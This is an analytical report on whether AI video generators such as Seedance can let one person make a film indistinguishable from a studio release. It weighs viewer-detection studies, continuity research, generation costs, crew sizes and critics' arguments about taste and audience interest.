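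A reviewer at the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 generated something more ambitious for *马斯克要用AI打造《奥德赛》电影，我用小云雀Seedance 2.5提前实现了* (2026), a 30-second sea battle in the style of the *Odyssey*. Five Greek warships face boulders, fire arrows and boarding parties in turn, and some of the crews rescue men from the water while fighting back. The reviewer used an AI agent that takes a description, organises the request and suggests changes, so the model may have received much more detailed instructions than the reviewer typed. The article also reads a little like advertising. The test is fair evidence that Seedance 2.5 can organise a complicated fight without stunt footage, but it doesn't show that a couple of lines are enough.

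Filmmakers who need a particular performance have good reason to supply more than text, whether or not Robinson did. For Seedance 2.5, ByteDance improved motion references, green-screen editing and the use of "clay renders", plain computer-generated scenes that specify where things are and how they move. Neill Blomkamp, the director of *District 9*, generated every shot of his 13-minute film *Nightborne* with Seedance 2.0 but modelled the faces and voices on real actors, according to *Neill Blomkamp发布AI生成科幻短片Nightborne* (钟, 2026).

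### What each answer means for Reese

If Robinson used only a two-line prompt, Reese was right that one person made the clip with almost no work, though many discarded attempts would weaken that claim. The model would have supplied the choreography, camera work and editing, as well as the faces and the rooftop setting. Stunt coordinators and camera operators would then have as much reason to worry as visual effects artists.

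If Robinson guided the model with a fight that was itself generated, the caption was misleading. Reese's point would still largely hold, because making the clip would have required an extra step but no stunt performer or camera crew.

If footage of real stuntmen guided the clip, the claim of almost no labour is false, because somebody planned, performed, filmed and probably edited the fight. Robinson's own share of the work could still have been tiny, but the clip would no longer be evidence that a model can stage a good fight from a short description. It would also be weaker support for Reese's prediction about one person at a computer. It would not refute that prediction, since a filmmaker working alone could buy stock footage of a fight or film two friends going through the moves.

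Even if the model copied the punches rather than inventing them, it would still threaten other jobs. Kotaku thought the clip was probably "just face replacement and background creation" on top of existing footage. Visual effects artists earn their living from that work, and studios pay a great deal for the sets, locations, lighting and stars that the model would have replaced.

Stunt performers would not be safe either, even though the model still needed their movements. According to Peterson, the same footage was used for both an anime fight and a fight between Cruise and Pitt. If filmmakers can reuse a performance this way, two stuntmen might be paid for one day in front of a green screen and lose the work on every later film that uses their moves.

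## "Indistinguishable": from fifteen seconds to a full-length film

However Robinson made the Cruise–Pitt clip, it looked professional to Reese, and from those 15 seconds he predicted a whole film that nobody could tell from a studio release. In its weakest sense, "indistinguishable" means that a viewer cannot tell that a single shot is generated. It is much harder to keep a viewer from noticing for the length of a film, and harder still on a cinema screen. Since late 2025 researchers have run many experiments on single shots but hardly any on whole films or cinema screens, so most claims about those are extrapolation.

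### Can viewers spot a single generated shot?

One of the largest experiments is *The Turing Reel*, which the American video-generation company Runway published in January 2026 to promote its Gen-4.5 model. Runway took the first frames of stock videos and had the model generate what came next. It then showed 1,043 people ten real and ten generated clips, each five seconds long. They judged 57.1% of the clips correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. Runway generated each clip only once, rather than choosing the best of several attempts.

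The company's headline was that fewer than one person in ten could tell the difference, but it counted only people who got at least 15 of the 20 clips right, a hard target with so few clips. If every participant had had exactly the average ability, about 8% would have reached it, close to the 9.5% who did. The headline therefore adds little to the 57.1% and doesn't show that everyone else saw no difference. The model was also worse at faking people, the category that includes a fight between two film stars. Participants scored 58–65% on those clips and below chance on animals and architecture.

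Academic studies have produced similar figures. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed 973 American adults 18 short, silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. The participants were right 62.5% of the time, after the researchers had removed generated clips that looked plainly artificial. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) used clips compressed to imitate repeated reposting on social media. On 22 of these clips, 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists were together right 54.7% of the time, and the specialists did no better than the students.

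*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) tested the clips most like Robinson's. Its 87 viewers identified only 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had generated from text. The figure was 55% for film-style scenes, but that is based on only two clips. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used five-second clips of one person speaking in public. Viewers identified 52.6% of the generated ones, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections, which consist largely of altered or animated faces. This suggests that fakes have become more convincing, though the collections differ in method as well as age.

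Of these teams, only Liang, Ma and colleagues tested Seedance 2.0, in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026). Twenty reviewers watched scenes of wars, disasters and other emergencies that nine generators had continued from a real first frame. They labelled Seedance's clips as generated 40.7% of the time, the lowest share of the nine.

Accuracy alone is an awkward measure, because people also mistake real footage for AI. If generated video were truly indistinguishable, viewers would accept it as real exactly as often as they accept real footage. Five of the studies allow that comparison:

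| Study | Generated clips judged real | Real clips judged real | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 43.9% | 58.0% | 14 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, text-to-video only | 57% | 64% | 7 |
| Liu and colleagues | 55.5% | 66.9% | 11 |
| Shykula and colleagues | 47.4% | 76.0% | 29 |
| Liang and colleagues, Seedance 2.0 only | 51.9% | 71.9% | 20 |

The clips and viewers differ too much for the rows to be ranked against each other, but every row has a gap, so viewers were picking up on something. Viewers also took real footage for AI between 23% and 42% of the time (right-hand figures), so requiring that nobody suspect a generated film would be too strict. It would only have to arouse no more suspicion than a filmed one.

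People are better at spotting generated video when they can look more closely. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let 40 people watch each five-second clip twice, and their accuracy was 78.4%. Viewers' eyes followed the most noticeable movement the first time and moved towards mistakes the second time. In one Veo 3.1 clip, juice pours from a dispenser but its level stays the same, and viewers looked at the level more on the second viewing. The team had chosen scenes that show physical processes, which generators handle poorly, so the second viewing may not fully explain the higher score. In *Real or Synthetic?* by Klein, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), 36 observers compared a real clip with a generated one and reliably identified the fake. Unnatural body movement caught their attention more than flaws in texture did.

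A fight scene is mostly body movement and physical contact, so these results suggest that the Cruise–Pitt clip should be harder to pass off as real than a landscape. The researchers made detection easier than in a cinema by asking people to look for generated clips, which audiences rarely do. But most of the clips were silent, which made detection harder. Xue and colleagues removed the sound partly because generated clips often had obvious mismatches between sound and picture. A film with dialogue would also have to match sound to picture, and the clip that impressed Reese had no dialogue.

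These studies support Reese's first step for single shots and ordinary viewers, who accept clips from the best generators as real about half the time. But he called the clip "professional", and none of the studies tested people who make films for a living. The specialists in Liu's study worked on AI, and Sarfraz and colleagues deliberately recruited people with no professional experience of video production.

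### What a leaderboard rank means

Companies prefer to quote leaderboards such as Arena and Artificial Analysis, which turn people's blind votes between pairs of clips into chess-style Elo scores. A model that is *d* points ahead of another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. In spring 2026, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, Seedance 2.0 scored 1,460 on Arena for text-to-video and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 scored 1,444. By the formula, voters would choose Seedance only about 52% of the time.

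Real footage isn't among the clips being compared, so the scores don't measure how close a model comes to it. If every model improved by the same amount, the scores would not change. Voters may also prefer a clip because it is prettier or follows the prompt better, neither of which makes it more convincing as film.

HappyHorse led Seedance on Artificial Analysis for silent clips generated from an image, which is close to the task that Liang and colleagues set. Yet their reviewers spotted HappyHorse's clips 55.9% of the time and Seedance's only 40.7%. Runway's Gen-4.5 had also topped the site's chart, as ETCentric's *Runway Gen-4.5 Video Debuts at No. 1 on Video Arena Chart* reported, while still having trouble with cause and effect; a door might open before anyone used the handle. Leaderboards help people choose a generator, but they provide very little evidence about Reese's prediction.

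### Four hundred and eighty clips

Suppose a two-hour film consists of 480 clips of 15 seconds, and each clip independently has a 99% chance of passing unnoticed. That rate is far better than any result above, yet the chance that all 480 pass is 0.99^480, or about 0.8%. With 30-second clips, the film needs only 240, and the chance rises to about 9%.

That improvement depends on a 30-second clip being as reliable as a 15-second one, even though it has more time in which to go wrong. If the 99% applies to each 15 seconds of film, a 30-second clip passes only 98% of the time, and the chance that the whole film passes is again 0.8%. Longer clips help if they have fewer errors per minute, but their length alone isn't evidence of that.

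A filmmaker can regenerate bad clips, so the task is easier than the sum makes it look. At a 99% pass rate, about five of the 480 clips would need replacing. Even if only half of all attempts were good enough, the film would take about 960 attempts. But the filmmaker has to notice the bad clips. At the 99% pass rate, catching nine in ten of the flaws that an audience would see would raise the chance of a clean film from 0.8% to about 62%. Repeated viewing should help, since the people in Shi's experiment looked towards the errors on their second viewing.

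Failures also tend to cluster. A model that cannot draw the villain's hands will fail in all the villain's scenes and perhaps nowhere else. For the same average failure rate, a completely clean film is therefore more likely than it would be if shots failed independently. One odd shot also may not reveal that a film was made with AI. Big studio films are full of computer-generated effects, some of them poor, and an audience that sees a rubbery leap in a superhero film will probably take it for one of those.

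The calculation also overestimates the odds because it ignores how the clips fit together. The 480 clips have 479 joins between them. If each join also has a 99% chance of looking right, the chance that every clip and every join passes on the first attempt falls below 0.01%. Regenerating a clip to fix one join can spoil the next. Some mistakes also involve scenes that are far apart, such as a scar that moves to the other cheek an hour later. Ordinary films have continuity errors too, but a script supervisor helps limit them, and the actors' faces stay the same from one day of shooting to the next.

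### From one shot to the next

Researchers have started to measure continuity on a small scale. In *PersonaShot*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled about 1,000 sequences averaging 5.3 shots and used them to test generators on 16 measures. Some cover physical continuity, such as whether a character stays in the same place and an object in the same condition after a cut. Others cover emotion or film grammar. One checks the 180-degree rule, which keeps the camera on one side of the characters so that they do not seem to swap places. Another checks whether two people in conversation appear to look at each other.

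Generators that produced attractive individual shots often failed these tests. Bodies and objects went back to an earlier state, moods changed abruptly across a cut, and the spatial relations between shots became inconsistent. AI models did the scoring, although Wang and colleagues found that the scores agreed well with human experts' scores. An audience might forgive some of these faults, but they don't show up when people judge five-second clips one at a time, so the detection experiments overstate how close the technology is to producing a film.

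Even ambitious research on long videos deals with ones that are short by cinema's standards. *CineDance* (2026) presents a million training sequences averaging 92.8 seconds and 24.2 shots, and describes long stories told in many shots as "largely underexplored". At that rate of cutting, a two-hour film would have nearly 1,900 shots. In the test set for *ViMax* (2026), a system that turns stories into video, a "long" story has three or four scenes and 12 to 16 shots. Filmmakers have gone well beyond these lengths by checking and repairing continuity by hand, so the research limits indicate how much the software can keep consistent unaided.

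### On a cinema screen

None of these experiments took place in a cinema. At 720p, a Seedance 2.0 frame has less than half the pixels of a standard 2K cinema image and about a tenth of the pixels of a 4K image. Software can enlarge the picture, but it has to fill in detail that was never there, and viewers can see that added detail more clearly on a large screen.

Alexander Gorokhov, of the Russian visual effects studio CGF, wrote *Seedance 3.0 и новые нейросети меня не волнуют. И вот почему* ("Seedance 3.0 and the new neural networks don't worry me, and here's why") late in 2026 to explain why new generators had not changed his work much. He wrote that viewers will not find one fully AI-generated shot in CGF's projects. The studio does use its own AI, trained on its own films. Its artists run raw green-screen footage through a network to get an image of the finished scene, so that everyone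 can see what they are aiming for. That image is not fit to show in a cinema, so the artists still have to make the real one.

Gorokhov's examples are about control at least as much as realism. An artist may send a colleague a generated picture and say that one small spot is exactly right and everything else is wrong. Such a picture can help them discuss a shot, but it can't serve as the finished shot, however lifelike it looks. An effects house has to match a particular actor, lens and set, and change one detail at the director's request without disturbing the rest. Someone generating a whole film alone can accept whatever looks good, so limited control is less of an obstacle for the filmmaker in Reese's prediction than for CGF.

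Gorokhov ran no test, and he works for a business that sells effects, so he is no more neutral about generators than the companies that make them. He wrote that the race between generators has had little influence on big films "so far", but he made an exception for Kling 4.0, one of the newest models. He was delighted by how it removes unwanted things from footage.

### Months, years or a stubborn last tenth

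Critics drew opposite conclusions from the same 15 seconds. Schager, in The Daily Beast, found the clip "virtually indistinguishable from reality". Since nobody could have made it a year earlier, he thought films on a par with the studios' might be "mere years (if not months)" away. No Film School answered that kind of reasoning by arguing that a machine can do 90% of a job quickly, but the last 10% is very hard. It suspected the technology would fail at natural costumes, recognisable landmarks and the demands of a cinema screen, and it declined to worry until it saw a story sustained for at least five minutes. Peterson, the developer who disputed the two-line caption, rejected any prediction based on past gains.

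Peterson's position is too strong. Past improvements don't guarantee more, but they are evidence that more will come, and usually better evidence than a hunch about where they will stop. His caution is more justified against people who name a date, given the record of earlier predictions.

Joe Russo's two-year deadline for a fully AI-made film passed in April 2025. About a year before setting that deadline, he had made a vaguer prediction. According to The A.V. Club, he told Variety that it would be "over" once a viewer at home could interrupt an AI Tom Cruise and ask how he had filmed the scene. The release of Sora 2 in the autumn of 2025 prompted another round of declarations that people would now generate their own entertainment. The A.V. Club wrote that the alarm lasted a week before people got bored. The app's daily users fell from about a million at launch to under half a million, and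 in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

Sora's failure is weaker evidence against Reese than The A.V. Club made it sound. People stopped using an app that cost an estimated $1 million a day to run, which suggests weak demand for short novelty clips. But the videos did not get worse, and clips from the same model were among those that Xue's participants struggled to identify. Insiders and enthusiasts have, however, been bad at predicting timing, which is a reason to doubt Reese's "in next to no time", whatever one thinks of the direction he predicts.

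Progress continued after February. Alibaba's HappyHorse caught up with Seedance within two months. In July, Seedance 2.5 doubled the length of a single output and raised the limit on reference files from 15 to 50. In ByteDance's example of extending a clip, a boy with a football runs through an underground train, and the prompt asks for another 30 seconds in which he runs out of the doors with the same man chasing him. ByteDance says the model keeps characters and settings consistent over several minutes. It also reworked skin, eyes, lighting and colour to reduce what it calls the "overly artificial look" of AI video. None of the detection experiments above included version 2.5, so the only evidence for its gains in realism is ByteDance's own claims and the samples it chose.

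By December 2026, Blomkamp's *Nightborne*, at 13 minutes, and Cardoza's episodes, at up to 30, have met No Film School's demand for five minutes. Whether they meet its standard of quality is a matter of taste. Ten months have passed without a generated feature that audiences have been shown to mistake for a studio's, so Schager's "months" have run out in any ordinary sense, though there is still time left in his "years".

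He and No Film School could both be right. Suppose that 90% of generated clips already pass. To have an even chance of getting 480 good ones in a row without regenerating any, a filmmaker would need a pass rate of about 99.86%. The failure rate would have to drop from one in ten to about one in 700, which means halving about six times, so most of the work would indeed lie in the last tenth. That would take a year and a half if failures halved every three months, or six years if they halved once a year. Regenerating failed clips would shorten the wait, but the need for continuity between clips would lengthen it. Neither critic offered a rate, and the published scores measure which clips people like or how good a model is on average, rather than how often it fails, which is what a filmmaker needs to know.

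## "One person at a computer": crews and costs of AI-made films

Reese predicted that a single person would make a film as polished as a studio's. Crew size is easier to measure than polish. By early December 2026, filmmakers had finished several features and at least one long-running series from generated video, and many had reported their crew size, production time or costs. Nearly all these figures come from the filmmakers or from companies that sell AI tools, and both benefit from reporting small crews and low costs.

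Strictly, "one person" means that one human does all the human work on the film, with no hired actors, composer or editor. Loosely, it means that one author makes the decisions and pays others for help. The loose meaning needs a limit, or it would include Christopher Nolan, who also writes, directs and hires people. A fair limit is the help that an individual could arrange without a company's backing, such as a few voice actors and a score.

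### Working alone

Kavan Cardoza is the closest match to Reese's "one person at a computer." His monthly fantasy series *The Chronicle of Bones*, already a success on YouTube, follows half a dozen storylines and a large cast, according to the Miami Herald. Cardoza says he has become completely dependent on Seedance because it keeps characters consistent between shots.

He creates every character the same way, starting with photographs. For one called "the last lost boy", he took self-portraits in a three-faced mask and a tattered brown jacket. He used these as references to generate a stylised person, then gave him a personality, a backstory and fixed visual details. He fed the new images back to Seedance so that the model had the same face and clothes as a reference for each shot.

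PJ, who runs the AI production company Genre.ai, reports in *The Ultimate Seedance 2.0 Guide to making Viral Films* that Cardoza can make a 20-minute episode alone in three weeks. Cardoza has a decade of experience making music videos. In an earlier half-hour AI film, he put most of the characters in helmets, which suited the limits of the tools at the time.

Neither account covers the voices or the music, so Cardoza may fall slightly short of the strict definition. PJ writes that Freepik, which sells AI image and video tools, now finances Cardoza's work to show off its product. ByteDance gives free monthly credits to favoured filmmakers, and the Miami Herald presents Cardoza as one of them. Companies promoting their products therefore seem to pay for much of his one-person production.

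Ash Koosha has made a feature in much the same way. His company, Fountain 0, announced *Odysseus: The Fall* in July 2026, just ahead of Nolan's own film of the *Odyssey*. Basir's *AI Odyssey film made for thousands* (2026) reports that it runs 135 minutes and cost thousands of dollars, compared with $250 million for Nolan's film. Koosha wrote and directed the film, composed the score and used his own likeness for Odysseus. Reese had named Nolan as an example of the talent a solo filmmaker would need, and Koosha chose to compete with him directly. gen-ai.news' *The 2.5-hour AI-generated Odyssey movie is 2.5 hours too long* (2026), a summary of a review in The Verge, describes the film as well short of basic cinematic standards.

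Koosha comes very close to meeting the strict definition, and his example shows that one person can now finish a feature-length film. It isn't evidence that one person can make a film anyone would mistake for a Hollywood production.

Kévin Mendiboure made *Catacombs*, a science fiction short set in a ruined Paris, from an idea he had considered unmakeable for ten years. Dean (2026), in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*, reports that the film took one filmmaker 242 hours, or about six working weeks. He generated a shot every four and a half minutes on average.

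### Fifteen people in Cannes, thirty-one in Los Angeles

*Hell Grind* is a 95-minute action fantasy about four street thieves, one of whom lands in the underworld after a botched heist. Aitore Zholdaskali directed it and wrote it with Adilkhan Yerzhanov. It was first screened in Cannes on 16 May 2026, during the festival but at a separate industry event, and The A.V. Club ran the headline "AI movie hallucinates 'Cannes' debut". Fifteen people made the film in two weeks, using Seedance 2.0 and software from Higgsfield, a San Francisco company whose staff were part of the crew. The Wall Street Journal reported that it cost $500,000, including $400,000 for computing.

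The crew generated 15-second clips repeatedly until they had usable versions. According to Adil Alimzhanov, a content lead at Higgsfield, the prompts averaged 3,000 words each and included camera directions, reminders to respect the laws of physics and instructions to avoid the sheen that gives AI video away. Robinson's prompt, by comparison, was two lines long. The film is as long as 380 full clips, so one 3,000-word prompt per clip would total more than a million words, though the crew presumably reused most of the text. Even with such detailed prompts, Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, said that some of the process felt like a slot machine.

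*Hell Grind* had a crew of fifteen, which is tiny for an action feature but far more than one author with a little help. It therefore supports a prediction of much smaller crews rather than Reese's prediction of one person at a computer.

*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a film made up of four dystopian science fiction stories, opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026. It looks at first like the solo success that Reese had in mind. Its director, Zack London, gained more than 1.5 million Instagram followers by posting AI-generated shorts as Gossip Goblin. Generative AI produced every image in the film, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, called it the first AI-generated film released in US cinemas.

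But London told CBS News that about 31 people had worked on it in 60-hour weeks for a year, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). In the same interview, he denied that "I clicked a button and out came a movie". Human actors perform all the voices, and the music is also human-made. The singer Grimes appears briefly in person, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI produced every image. London compares the technique to a new form of computer graphics. According to *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026), he sees it as a way to save money and let smaller teams put more on screen.

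London's film therefore fails the strict test and, because Fable Studios is behind it, the loose one as well. Its producer, Edward Saatchi, has been selling it to cinemas on the opposite claim, that it is the work of "a human team". Takahashi (2026), in *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters*, quotes him as saying that the trailer has had 16 million views. Stereogum was scornful in *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film* (2026), published a month before tickets went on sale, and pointed to the scathing Cannes reviews of Steven Soderbergh's John Lennon documentary, which also used AI. After the film opened, Camp (2026), in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*, found the reviews mixed. The wide release is due on 22 January 2027.

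### Films that keep the camera

Other directors want generated footage for only part of a film. Steven Schneider, the producer of *Paranormal Activity*, announced the horror film *Terrarium* in May 2026, with Jason Zada as director. The Miami Herald reported that Zada plans to shoot it on a soundstage with union actors and decide later which parts to generate. He writes, casts, prompts and edits at the same time, and rewrites the script in response to the day's generated clips. He calls these clips "dailies", the film industry's word for a day's raw footage.

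Rupert Wainwright plans to make *Sebastian*, about a Christian saint in third-century Rome, partly on location in Europe and partly with AI. Both films were still being planned in July. Zada had not yet filmed his actors, and Wainwright had recently met Seedance executives about using the tool.

Neither film is much of a test of the claim about one person, since both directors still plan an ordinary shoot. Wainwright could save a great deal on sets and crowds for ancient Rome and still need a camera crew. A partly AI-generated film that did reach an audience is *Be Brave*, a documentary about Renzo Rosso, the founder of the fashion label Diesel. B.T.'s *Omdiskuteret AI-film får premiere på filmfestival i Venedig* (2026) reported its premiere at the Venice festival on 10 September.

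Neill Blomkamp's *Nightborne* falls somewhere in between. It isn't strictly a solo film, because its generated characters depend on real actors' faces and voices. The online reaction was hostile, according to GamesRadar+'s *District 9 and Gran Turismo director has made a fully AI film*.

### What two hours costs to generate

Zada estimates that 15 seconds of high-definition video costs $5. At that rate, the 480 clips in a two-hour film would cost $2,400 if the filmmaker kept every clip. Filmmakers discard most of the clips they generate, so the actual cost is higher and depends on how many they discard.

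The price per clip is also uncertain. Zada's figure works out to $20 a minute. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives the provider's price as $0.30 a second, or $18 a minute. Artificial Analysis puts Seedance at $9 a minute with sound, and Google's Veo at $24. Differences in resolution and providers' margins may explain the gap. The table gives the cost of a two-hour film at the lowest and highest Seedance prices.

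| Share of clips kept | Clips generated | At $5 per clip | At $9 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 480 | $2,400 | $1,080 |
| One in 10 | 4,800 | $24,000 | $10,800 |
| One in 36 | about 17,300 | about $87,000 | $39,000 |
| One in 50 | 24,000 | $120,000 | $54,000 |

The "one in 36" row comes from *Steelay*, a 90-minute Korean feature. Ham Seul-gi, who runs Ainos Studio, screened it in Seoul in September 2026 and claimed that it contains no conventional computer graphics. *AI Filmmaking Delivers 90-Min Feature Without CG* (Cross, 2026) reports that the studio assembled it from 13,000 clips of about 15 seconds. The clips would run for about 54 hours, so the film can contain only about one thirty-sixth of the material. If the figures are right, generating the clips would have cost about $65,000 at Zada's price.

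PJ's experience supports this. He made a three-minute video based on the science fiction novel *Red Rising*, and one battle in it took more than 100 clips of 15 seconds each. That is at least 25 minutes of footage for a scene under three minutes long. He had also generated thousands of still images, including 30 possible looks for each character, before choosing which to use as references.

A Chinese columnist gives a much lower discard rate. TMTPost's *Seedance 正杀死爱奇艺们* ("Seedance is killing the iQiyis", after a Chinese streaming service) puts the usable share of clips at 20% before Seedance 2.0 and 90% with it. At that rate, a filmmaker could generate two hours of footage for under $2,700. But the column is about short dramas, which are serials with stock plots such as revenge and rebirth. Makers who release them in bulk can use any clip without an obvious fault, while someone making a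 feature may also reject a clip because the actor looks bored.

By the same account, a team of four or five can make 80 episodes in five days, and a married couple made more than 500 in just over two months from two desks at home. The column gives the total cost as 800–1,000 yuan per finished minute, roughly $110–140. That is several times the price of generating a minute, even allowing for discards, so the rest presumably pays for people to write, plan and edit. These dramas are the best evidence that one or two people can produce a lot of watchable video for very little money, although Reese's prediction was not about serials made for phones.

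Koosha's budget also looks tight at the prices in the table. His film is as long as 540 clips. If "thousands of dollars" means less than $10,000, he could afford fewer than four attempts at each clip at Zada's price, or about eight at the lower price. A harsh review is less surprising for a film with so few retakes, though more retakes would not have fixed a bad script.

For Cardoza, a 30-minute episode would cost $600 if he kept everything he generated and nearly $22,000 at *Steelay*'s rate. At one episode a month, the higher figure is about $260,000 a year. Nobody has published his discard rate, but the range shows why free credits and a sponsor matter to someone working alone. Zada said big studios had received quotes of $2 million for unrestricted access to Seedance.

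### Where the money for *Hell Grind* went

*Hell Grind* cost about $5,300 per finished minute, nearly 600 times the $9 minimum for a minute of Seedance video. Computing made up about $4,200 of the film's per-minute cost, and everything else about $1,050.

The $1,050 adds up to $100,000 for the whole film. If all of that went on wages, 15 people working for two weeks would each earn about $3,300 a week. That would be reasonable pay for skilled work, but it would leave nothing for music, sound or any time the writers spent on the script beforehand.

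Discarded clips can explain the $400,000 computing bill only if the crew threw away tens of thousands of them. At $5 each, that sum buys 80,000 clips, or about 210 for every one in the film. At $9 a minute, it buys nearly 180,000. The crew could just about have watched all 80,000, which run for 333 hours, or about an hour and a half per person per day. But if they discarded clips at *Steelay*'s rate, the video would have cost less than $70,000, and some $330,000 would have gone on other things.

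Part of it probably paid for still images of characters and settings, and part may have paid for enlarging the picture to fit a cinema screen. Higgsfield may also have counted its own tools at the price it charges customers, in which case some of the $400,000 was a charge from the company to itself. So an outsider might not be able to get the same film made for $500,000, though it might cost much less for someone willing to take longer.

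### How long it would take one person

Time is a bigger obstacle to Reese's prediction than money. Even $87,000 is small for a feature film, and some individuals could afford it, but somebody has to write the prompts, watch the results and choose between them. The pace of three productions gives a rough idea of how long one person would need to make two hours of film.

| Production | Work reported | Time for two hours, working alone |
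|---|---|---|
| *The Chronicle of Bones* | One person, 3 weeks for 20 minutes | 18 weeks |
| *Hell Grind* | 15 people, 2 weeks for 95 minutes | 38 weeks |
| *The Patchwright* | 4 months for 20 minutes | 2 years |

*The Patchwright*, one of London's earlier shorts, has more than 10 million views. The four-month figure comes from PJ's *Gossip Goblin's Crazy Workflow for Building Original Worlds*. If London had help, the two-year estimate is too low. An estimate based on Mendiboure's pace is similar. He averaged about 13 generations an hour, so the 17,300 clips in the "one in 36" row would take him 1,300 hours, or 32 weeks.

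A determined person could plausibly finish such a film in four months to two years, which is less time than many novelists take to write a book. Lack of time therefore doesn't rule out the strict version of Reese's claim, at least for films of the quality these people achieved.

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is far outside that range. If all 31 people stayed for the full year, it took 31 person-years of work, not counting the long hours. London had already made popular shorts with far less labour, but he used a large team for a film that would play in cinemas. PJ, who believes small teams are the future, isn't planning to work alone either. He wants to make a series for $20–30 million that looks like it cost $200 million, with union actors and some filmed material.

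As London's and PJ's ambitions have moved closer to Hollywood's, their plans have come to involve more people, even though they know these tools better than almost anyone. They may be hiring because they have backers and deadlines, rather than because the work is impossible alone. *Hell Grind* shows how much a bigger crew can shorten the schedule.

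## Talent, taste and whether audiences would care

Reese also predicted that if the one person at a computer had Nolan's "talent and taste", the film would be "tremendous". That is a claim about whether the film is worth watching, while "indistinguishable" was a claim about whether it looks as if it had been shot with a camera. Realism and worth don't always go together. Nobody would buy a ticket to see footage from a car-park security camera, though it is entirely realistic, and audiences love cartoons that could never pass for filmed life.

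Many of the replies to Reese deny that AI clips have any worth but hardly address their realism, which is what frightened him. His own claim about worth depended on the user's talent, and he conceded that an untalented person's film "will suck". Critics who show that the clips of February 2026 were empty therefore do not contradict him unless they also explain why a gifted user would fail or why audiences would reject the result.

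### The replies of Campbell, Morrison and Peterson

Heather Anne Campbell, a writer and executive producer on the animated series *Rick and Morty*, saw her social media accounts fill up with Seedance clips of anime, science fiction and superhero battles. She told The New York Times that she had yet to see anything good, poignant or even provocative, and that people were "swept up by the circus that came to town". She said such tools were at best "averaging machines" and argued that nobody had ever made the greatest art quickly or impersonally.

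Campbell's phrase describes a real tendency. A video model is trained on a huge amount of footage and, given a vague request, usually produces something typical of that footage. Great films are rarely typical, so making the images more lifelike would not solve the problem.

Reese could accept nearly all of that. A tool's average output doesn't limit what its best user can make with it, just as the number of dull photographs doesn't limit what a good photographer can do. A user can ask for something unusual, supply references and, above all, discard weak results. The makers of the Korean feature *Steelay* generated about 36 times as much material as they used. The best of 36 clips from one prompt will, on average, be better than about 97% of what the model produces from that prompt. But someone has to recognise the best clip, which takes what Reese calls "taste", and they can only choose from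 the shots the model generates.

Campbell's point about speed is weak against Reese, since AI films can be slow to make. Zack London spent a year on *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. Her point about impersonality is harder to answer, because part of a director's talent is getting performances out of actors and ideas out of a crew. Reese assumed that Nolan's talent would survive working alone at a computer, without actors or a crew.

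The writer-director Zack Morrison made the narrower complaint that a Spider-Man clip was "a screensaver" because it had "no story or dramatic spine", as TechRadar's *The internet says Hollywood is cooked* (2026) reported. In a good film, a fight changes something, and the audience knows what a character wants, who is in the way and what losing would mean. Without that, viewers have only movement to look at. Carrie Marshall, who wrote the article, thought the Cruise–Pitt fight had the same fault, and compared such clips to early cinema, when a train rolling into a station was enough to excite people.

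Morrison's complaint fits the wordless clip, in which the two men have no reason to fight. But a talented user can supply the missing story without the video model's help. Robinson's Epstein version gave the fight a ridiculous motive and soon drew far more views than the wordless clip, though probably much of that was due to Epstein's name. Marshall's comparison also partly supports Reese, because other filmmakers were soon telling stories with the same sort of camera that had filmed the train. But if story is what the clips lack, video generators are less of a threat to screenwriters than to stunt performers.

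Aron Peterson, the developer who disputed the two-line caption, argued that audiences pay for visible effort, risk and stars. Cruise, who is famous for doing his own stunts, is the obvious example. Someone watching him hang off an aircraft enjoys both the picture and knowing that he really did it. Even a perfectly realistic AI-generated stunt would lack the second pleasure for anyone who knew how it was made.

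Peterson's argument is the strongest objection to Reese's prediction, because it applies even to a user as gifted as Nolan. But it doesn't account for animated films, in which nobody is in danger, or for Reese's own *Deadpool* films, whose hero spends much of his time behind a mask. It also holds only if audiences know how a film was made and care enough to stay away.

### Jia Zhangke tries the same tool

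Jia Zhangke, the director who won the top prize at Venice in 2006 for *Still Life*, used Seedance 2.0 to make a short for Chinese New Year called *Jia Zhangke's Dance*. It appeared on X on 16 February, five days after Reese's first post. In the film, two Jias discuss whether AI films are dressed-up copies of human work or a new kind of art. One turns out to be an AI copy of the other, and they wander through settings that include recreated scenes from his earlier films. Seedance generated both men, and Jia himself did not act in it.

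Marshall much preferred it to the celebrity fights. She found it more human than most AI video, though some of the dialogue was stilted and some of the images had an unreal sheen. Pulliam-Moore was less enthusiastic, but he thought it showed that filmmakers skilled enough to work around the tool's limits could make "passable things". He pointed out that the shots are very short but edited to feel like parts of longer takes. People in the background sometimes vanish, and objects moving across the foreground hide some of these mistakes.

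The short supports half of what Reese said. A better filmmaker got better results from the same tool, partly through ordinary editing skill, but neither reviewer thought the film was anything like "tremendous". It was also a fairly easy test. Dao Insights' *Doubao and Jia Zhangke test AI filmmaking with Seedance 2.0 short film* describes the short as part of ByteDance's effort to present Seedance as a tool for serious filmmakers rather than for elaborate memes. A short about AI can also joke about the technology's oddness, which a family drama could not. Jia himself made modest claims for the film. He wrote that he was still learning, and that he wasn't worried about technology replacing film, since the camera "was once an unsettling invention" too.

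Neill Blomkamp fared worse with *Nightborne*, judging by The Verge's headline, *Neill Blomkamp’s new zombie AI ‘film’ is just slop warmed over*. He had described the film as a test and wants to make a full feature next.

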